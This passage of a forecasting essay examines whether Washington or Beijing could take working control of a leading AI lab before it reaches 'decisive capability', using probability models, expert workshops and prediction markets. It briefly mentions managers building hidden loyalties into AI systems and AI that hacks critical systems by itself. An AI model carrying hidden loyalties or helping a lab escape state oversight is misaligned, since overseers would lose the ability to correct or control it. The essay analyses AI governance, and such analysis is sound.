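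Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) disagrees, arguing that Beijing pursues frontier research and wide adoption together, that local governments have run AGI programmes since 2020, and that AI Plus contains targets linked to AGI. It also quotes President Xi Jinping urging the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In January 2026 Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

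These statements show ambition, but they don't show that Xi expects AGI soon. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* reports that Xi told colleagues at the same Politburo meeting to concentrate on everyday uses, and that at least a dozen prominent researchers and officials had publicly doubted that language models can reason. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the supposed race to AGI a misleading narrative. It says most of Beijing's influential advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises what the armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare, but autonomous drones and better battlefield networks don't require AGI.

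Government spending supports the same conclusion. According to ChinaTalk, a ministry programme listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and its projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 AI chips. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that money was for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials.

Beijing's guidance on the H200 is more revealing because Beijing gave up computing power now to help its chipmakers later. A government that expected AGI within two years would have good reason to let its labs buy every powerful chip they could get. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest. But Beijing could also have feared that Washington would cut off the supply at a critical moment, so the decision does not prove that its leaders think AGI is far away.

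Several founders of Chinese labs think AGI is within reach. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said AGI is the company's destination, and he met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025. Founders with that kind of access could persuade the leadership quickly. Chinese policy can also change fast. Trivium China notes that AI agents entered the Five-Year Plan within months of becoming popular.

Much of this evidence is from 2025, and none of it is later than METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. China's government is also more secretive than America's. But nothing on the public record in China is as specific as the American law requiring the Pentagon to plan for AGI. So slowness to recognise the stakes doesn't seem to be unique to the American system, even if many of the legal obstacles are.

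### Why steering is likelier than seizure

The Cairo Review argues that formally seizing a Chinese lab could destroy what makes it useful. The leading developers rely on young researchers, open research networks, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. If a nationalised lab lost its best people or had to answer to several layers of officials, it could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese policy documents stress pay, computing power and movement between companies and research institutes, which suggests that officials know they can't get good research just by ordering it.

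Chinese researchers can work elsewhere. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China, and although more of them now stay there, many have built careers abroad. Beijing could restrict travel, but getting inventive work from unhappy researchers would be harder. This argument for restraint would weaken once AI did most of the research, which is also why jhallard thinks an American government might do best to wait.

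The Cairo Review lists conditions that could push Beijing further, including an indispensable lab that resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, and labs that move their computing beyond the state's reach. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing, require government access and issue direct instructions before expropriating any lab.

Those measures could amount to a state takeover without nationalization. In a serious dispute over a training run, a Chinese lab would almost certainly have to give way to the party leadership. Beijing has apparently not used this power to direct how labs pursue AGI. Such a takeover might be hard to date, since it could consist of a few unpublished instructions.

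### The distance between Chinese and American models

The Chinese case matters more the closer China's labs are to the frontier. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 points, the highest on a broad index of AI capability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article puts the recent gap at three to six months and says it could grow to nine.

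Other measurements are mostly similar. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

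One contrary result came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which found in October that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below its American rivals on the benchmark LiveBench. But The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* notes that only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese. A small gap in scores may also take a long time to close, because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

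The gap between Chinese and American labs depends partly on American decisions. The US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that this alone should put Chinese labs about 13 months behind. Chinese labs close much of that gap through *distillation*, in which a lab puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. American labs have strengthened their defences against this, and the Commerce Department has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. If these rules force Chinese labs to train in China, the labs will have less computing power, but Beijing will have more control over it.

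### If a Chinese lab came first

With a lead of six to nine months, an American lab is more likely to automate AI research first, but a Chinese lab could get there first if it found a better method or the American labs paused. If that happened, officials heard about it after six weeks, and the leadership took another month to decide, an order could take effect about ten weeks after AGI, well within even the four-month window. An American government that learned and decided just as fast would still need about six more months to gain working control, even if the lab cooperated.

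The Chinese lab would probably also take longer to reach decisive capability. If labour and experiments matter equally to progress, a lab with the same research labour as a rival but a sixteenth of the computing power for experiments would move at a quarter of the rival's speed. Automated researchers need chips too, so the real disadvantage could be larger. China's strength in manufacturing might offset some of this, since Brookings credits it with a sizeable advantage in robots and autonomous vehicles.

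Chinese officials could waste their advantage by misunderstanding what the lab had built. If they mistook a system that automates research for an unusually good programming tool, they might tell the lab to sell it to factories. The founder might also play down the result to avoid Jack Ma's fate. But he would find it much harder than an American executive would to resist his government, which could detain him and his managers without waiting for a court.

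Many Chinese labs release their best models for anyone to download, and a lab that published AGI this way would give up most of its lead. DigiChina's *Forum* cites media reports that Beijing may restrict access to such models, but says it is unclear whether the motive is concern about safety or fear of leaking technology. A ban on publishing the strongest models would undercut the government's promotion of open-source AI abroad, so it would be a useful sign that the government's view of the stakes had changed.

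### How Chinese progress affects Washington

According to The Cairo Review, a Chinese breakthrough is one of four triggers that could move Washington towards a takeover. Smaller surprises have already attracted attention. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model cut Nvidia's value by almost $600 billion in one day. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 appeared to match some of Anthropic's best public models while the administration was still debating how to release Fable 5. A ban on Chinese models became a possibility after Kimi K3 in July, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation.

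All of these responses targeted Chinese companies, and none addressed who should command an American lab. Chinese progress can make American officials believe that AGI is close and matters to national power, which makes *R* earlier. But it also makes them reluctant to interrupt American labs. If the American lead is about seven months, a takeover that halted a lab's research for that long could erase the lead. A frightened administration might therefore give labs more chips and regulate them less.

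Events in America could also lead Beijing to recognise the stakes. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let private companies overrule it on strategic technology. It says that evidence of an American lab crossing a dangerous threshold is perhaps what would most push Beijing towards harder measures. A US government takeover of a lab would provide such evidence, and Beijing could respond within days.

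## What the timing does to forecasts of nationalization

Nobody knows when a lab will have decisive capability or when Washington could have the lab under working control, so the timing objection makes a takeover less likely but does not rule it out. A rough calculation can show how much less likely. Its numbers are illustrative, but the dates come from the ranges worked out earlier.

### The chance that the state is in time

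Let *G* = *R* + *L* be the date on which the US government could have working control of the leading lab if it tried. If the lab automates AI research in December 2027 and needs two more years to reach decisive capability, *D* falls in December 2029. If officials recognise the stakes only when AI research is automated and then need eighteen months to gain control, *G* falls in June 2029. On average, the government could have control six months before the lab reaches decisive capability.

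Both dates could be wrong by years. Assume that each follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 24 months for *D* and 18 months for *G*. *D* then has about a two-in-three chance of falling within two years of December 2029. The chance that *G* comes before *D* is

*P* = Φ(*m* / *s*), where *s*² = 24² + 18² − 2*r* × 24 × 18

Here *m* is the average margin in months, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the dates, *r* is the correlation between them, and Φ is the normal cumulative probability. If the dates are unrelated, *r* is 0 and *s* is 30 months, so the chance is Φ(6/30), or about 58%. If *r* is 0.8, *s* falls to about 14 months and the chance rises to 66%.

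| Average margin | What could produce it | Chance if the dates are unrelated | Chance if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months in the state's favour | The lab cooperates, and control takes six months instead of eighteen | 73% | 89% |
| 6 months in the state's favour | The central case above | 58% | 66% |
| 6 months against the state | The window after AGI lasts one year instead of two | 42% | 34% |
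| 18 months against the state | The deadline is AGI itself (*A*), not decisive capability | 27% | 11% |

The normal distribution is a crude choice because it gives a 7% chance that *D* fell before December 2026, which evidently did not happen. It also leaves out the possibility that no lab ever becomes strong enough to hold off its government, in which case it would never be too late for the state to take control.

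### Why the two dates move together

Visible progress in AI brings decisive capability nearer and also alarms officials. Mythos did both in 2026, as a step towards stronger systems and the main reason Trump reversed his position on testing. If progress is a year faster than expected, the labs will reach decisive capability a year earlier, but officials may also become alarmed a year earlier, which would leave them roughly the same amount of time to act.

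If evidence of the stakes grows as AGI approaches, the date when the state acts will be correlated with the date when a lab builds AGI. That correlation only makes the gap between the two dates more predictable, which helps whichever side is ahead on average. If the state is ahead by six months, a correlation of 0.8 raises its chance of acting in time from 58% to 66%. If it is six months behind, the same correlation lowers its chance from 42% to 34%. The correlation therefore supports a forecast of nationalization only if the state would be in time on average anyway, or if alarm also speeds up its response.

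The extreme case is a government that reacts only when it sees AGI. Then *G* = *A* + *L*, and if *W* is the length of the window after AGI, *D* = *A* + *W*, so *D* − *G* = *W* − *L*. The date of AGI cancels out, and the result depends only on whether the window is longer than the response time. An eighteen-month response would come six months early if the window were two years, and fourteen months late if it were four months.

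Hidden progress also breaks the link. When a lab keeps a breakthrough for internal use, *D* moves closer, but officials who see only public models have no new reason to hurry. If they learn of it four months late, the average margin shrinks from six months to two. If the two dates also stop moving together, the state's chance falls from 66% to 53%.

### From being in time to taking over

A government that recognises the stakes of AGI in time may still leave the labs in private hands, and a takeover it attempts may fail. If the state has a 58% chance of recognising the stakes in time, a 30% chance of then attempting a takeover, and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries, the chance of a state takeover before a lab reaches decisive capability is about 14%.

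The 30% is a judgement, and half or double that could also be reasonable. A president frightened by a Chinese breakthrough might well take over a lab, and there is already some pressure to nationalize. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. But the current administration prefers private development, and some of the most alarmed legislators want to ban superintelligence, not build it. Free-market groups would also fight a takeover. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.

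The 80% allows for a court that hands the company back, researchers who resign, and managers who have built hidden loyalties into the systems.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Chance of takeover across that range | Chance of takeover if the input were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state is in time | 58% | 34–89% | 8–21% | 24% |
| A government in time chooses takeover | 30% | 10–60% | 5–28% | 46% |
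| The takeover succeeds | 80% | 50–95% | 9–17% | 17% |

The government's choice matters most. The forecast is the product of the three inputs, and the 30% for that choice could more than triple, while the 58% and 80% could not even double. On these numbers, a government certain to be in time would still have only a 24% chance of taking over a lab, so the timing objection lowers the forecast by about ten percentage points. The chance that officials don't want a takeover lowers it by more than thirty.

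Timing could still make nationalization very unlikely almost by itself. With a four-month window, an eighteen-month response and a correlation of 0.8, the state has a 17% chance of acting in time, and the chance of nationalization drops to 4%.

Varying one input at a time also ignores how the inputs depend on each other. A severe AI attack on the power grid could make officials both faster and more willing to take over. Suppose the state has a 73% chance of being in time and a 60% chance of choosing takeover after such a warning event, but 42% and 10% without one. The chance of a successful takeover is then 35% with the event and 3% without it. If the event has a 50% chance of happening, the overall chance is 19%, compared with 16% from multiplying the averages of the inputs. Most of the probability of a takeover therefore comes from futures where a warning event happens first.

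### How often the government has controlled new technologies

Historical base rates suggest a higher figure than 14%. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney examined whether government-led projects had developed each of 35 American innovations. The government led 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), 40% of general-purpose technologies such as the computer, and 23% of past AI breakthroughs. If all five groups are equally relevant to advanced AI, their statistical tool gives a 59% chance that the government will lead its development, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

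Anderson-Samways's earlier, smaller dataset gives an overall rate of about 28% for technologies since the 1880s. The rate was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in other years, so the rate a forecaster uses should depend on their view of relations with China. These percentages are based on fewer than 30 cases, and some of the coding is debatable. For example, the decoding of the human genome is coded as having no government control, although the government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it.

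Both datasets also count projects that the government led from the start, often because no company was willing to pay for them. That is easier than what the government would have to do with AGI, which is to take over work that private companies are already funding. A participant in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasting workshop pointed out that their data contained no case of nationalization. The 23% rate for past AI breakthroughs is probably the most relevant.

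The 2025 workshop brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked at the Pentagon or the CIA. Their forecasts assumed that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States would develop an AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times faster. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first such system, with the policy experts averaging 40% and the forecasters 28%. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

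*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* breaks the 34% down by the form a state project would take. A consortium of several labs accounts for 14 percentage points and a contract with a single company for 9. A government laboratory and the nationalization of a company partway through the work account for 4 each, and legal compulsion for 3. So even people who thought a state project fairly likely expected that it would most likely come about by agreement.

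The workshop's definition requires the government to be in charge before the system exists. In the calculation above, the government has a 27% chance of meeting that deadline if the dates are unrelated. Even a government that was sure to try would then have a 22% chance of success, well below 34%. The participants must have expected either slower AI or a faster government, which was reasonable in 2025 for a question that ran to 2035. However, four of them argued that the system might arrive within several years, before a slow government had a plan. Another suggested that officials might not be alarmed by faster AI research and would wait for a later milestone.

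The participants' 90% intervals ran from 11% to 61% on average. Three hours of discussion hardly changed their minds, and their first estimates predicted their final ones with an R² of 0.9.

### What forecasting sites expect

Public forecasts of nationalization range from 12% to 78%, largely because the questions define it differently. In December 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12% chance that the group would be part of a nationalized organisation. In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029.

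Traders on Kalshi, where people bet real money on events, thought government control was more likely. They were betting on whether the government would take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price implied a 37% chance on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, 2026) and later a 40% chance (Octagon AI, 2026). Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, so a few people could move the price. The wording also covers events that have little to do with AGI, so the market could pay out if the government ran a bankrupt AI start-up for a few months to keep a hospital system working.

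On Manifold, where people bet play money, the probabilities are higher still. In January 2025, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* listed a 42% chance that the government would nationalize a top US lab by 2030. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* put the figure at 65% by June 2026, with 39 forecasters. The probability on a similar question about OpenAI jumped 15 percentage points when Aschenbrenner published his essays, according to the chart on Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*.

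Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has the most careful definitions. In September 2025 it stood at 47% for "hard" and 78% for "soft" nationalization of any frontier company by 2030. The hard version requires majority ownership with voting rights, or comprehensive control over staff, executives and research. The soft version requires the government to have at least one power in two of three areas: management, operations and finance. Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, together with mandatory cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's, would be enough, even though the lab could still start any training run it liked.

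These prices all predate the Hugging Face break-in and the November elections. Few people traded on the Manifold questions, and none of the sites has a question on whether the government will have the final say before a lab can refuse, which is what the timing objection is about. The prices are a useful record of opinion, but the higher ones are weak support for a takeover forecast.

### What the replies to the objection save

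People who expect government control have several replies to the timing objection.

One reply is that soft control needs no new institution. Officials restricted Fable 5 within weeks under existing rules, and a federal agent needs no law to ask a lab's managers to keep him informed. Few managers would refuse. The government will therefore very likely have some influence over a lab before the lab reaches decisive capability. But the lab would keep the final say, so this reply does not support forecasts of nationalization or any other state takeover.

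An emergency order can be signed quickly, but an agency or a merged lab still takes time to organise. Suppose the eighteen-month response is all organisational work and Congress needs three months to pass a law first. The margin then falls from six months to three, and the chance of being in time falls from 58% to 54%. An emergency order that avoided the three months would restore those four percentage points. It would help much more if there were no shock and Congress took years, but that is also when a court would be most sceptical of it. A seizure would be nationalization in the fullest sense while it lasted; Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted 55 days. An order for priority access under the Defense Production Act would be soft control.

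A much stronger reply is that a takeover may still work after AGI, and the central calculation already includes this possibility. Moving the deadline from AGI to decisive capability raises the state's chance of being in time from 27% to 58%. Three participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought the government more likely to acquire a system once it existed and officials could see its importance. A takeover this late can still count as nationalization, but forecasters who expect the state to direct how AGI is built would be wrong.

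A lab could also invite the government in. This would help the timing most, because it cuts the response time from eighteen months to about six and raises the state's chance of acting in time to 73%. It may also make officials more willing to act, since they would avoid a fight with the company. The workshop participants listed reasons a lab might agree to a government contract, including money, legal protection, more influence over safety precautions, and fear that refusing would lead to something more coercive. One noted that a consortium might need only coordination from the government, not a large appropriation. If the lab can't later withdraw, the forecast would be right in substance, though the arrangement probably wouldn't be nationalization.

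### Soft nationalization as a rival forecast

Soft control is a reply to the timing objection, but *Soft Nationalization* also presents it as a forecast in which Washington adds one policy lever after another and may never need to own a lab. The Cairo Review predicts that the leading labs will stay private but operate like "regulated strategic infrastructure". It predicts that the government will bring this about mainly by improvising after each crisis, and less through legislation.

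This forecast has fitted 2026 better than the forecast of a government project has. The steps it predicts need no decision to take over a lab, and each can start within weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how soon experts expected one of the firmer steps, in which the United States, Britain or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In a survey that closed on 10 June, the median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days later, the US government issued its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it was close enough to suggest that the experts had underestimated how fast officials would move.

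The rival forecast is easy to satisfy, however, because Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies and government purchasing as nationalization. He concludes that it has already begun. He would also like any public stake to sit in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights. If such passive stakes count as nationalization, the timing objection does not weaken the forecast, but the forecast is no longer about who will control AGI.

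A gradual escalation also has a deadline if it is meant to put the government in charge. If it began with the June 2026 order and took three years, officials would have the final say in June 2029, the same date as in the central case. If the escalation were slower, or the window after AGI shorter, the government would be left with liaisons, reports and contracts at a lab that could ignore them.

The Cairo Review lists "loss of visibility" among the events that could push Washington to intervene further. The term refers to regulators learning too late about a training run or a jump in capability. Late discovery would therefore make officials more willing to take over a lab but leave them less time to do it.

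### Aschenbrenner's dates in December 2026

In 2024, Aschenbrenner attached dates to much of his forecast, so readers can compare it with events so far. The table uses the claims in his Situational Awareness chapter on the government project.

| Claim | His date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns big tech companies more than $100 billion a year | 2025/26 | Correct if chips count, since Nvidia's data-centre sales alone passed that level in its 2025 financial year |
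| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Largely correct in mathematics |
| A terrifying demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself | Before the mood in Washington changes | Mostly correct, because of Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in |
| A sombre mood in Washington | Around 2026/27 | Partly correct: many legislators are alarmed, but the president is not |
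| A government AGI project | "late 26/27/28" | None publicly known; two years remain |
| Labs merge and Congress appropriates trillions | With the project | No sign of either |
| AI agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027/28 | Not yet due; on course inside the leading labs |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028/29 | Not yet due; some forecasters now expect it sooner |
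| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not yet due |

His technical claims have held up well so far. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Few people with PhDs could have found it. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

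The political claims have proved less accurate. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, Axios summed up the situation in the same article as "no new laws, no real enforcement", even though the largest labs were asking for binding limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, had also said there was "no path forward without regulation". So industry resistance does not fully explain Washington's slowness in the autumn of 2026.

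It is too early to call the forecast of a government project wrong, because it allows until the end of 2028 and a secret project could already exist. Aschenbrenner also predicted that officials would act late, so slow progress in 2026 is roughly what he expected. But if his technical predictions keep coming true on time while his political ones come true late, the margin between *G* and *D* shrinks. His record so far is therefore mild evidence for the timing objection.

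### If AGI is decades away

Some people think the objection has little practical importance because AGI is a long way off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than lab leaders suggest when they warn of imminent superintelligence. If the panel's later median date of 2050 is right, Congress has time to create an agency through ordinary legislation, and to try again if the agency fails, before any lab has AGI.

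The panel's median forecast is 2050, but the experts may still think an early date is possible. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government could accept the panel's median and still have good reason to prepare for AGI by 2030.

Extra decades also help only if the government uses them. If officials ignore AGI until they see it, a four-month window would be as hard to meet in 2050 as in 2027. The long wait would probably produce better-informed officials and more experienced testing agencies, but it could also make them complacent.

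A late AGI would also weaken the case for a takeover. Aschenbrenner himself allows that ordinary regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly". If the state were certain to act in time, but patient officials had only a 15% chance of choosing a takeover, the overall chance would be 12%, slightly below the central estimate of 14%. The true figure might be higher, because several more presidents could choose differently. Still, anyone who dismisses the timing objection because AGI is far off can no longer rely on urgency to explain why governments would take over the labs.
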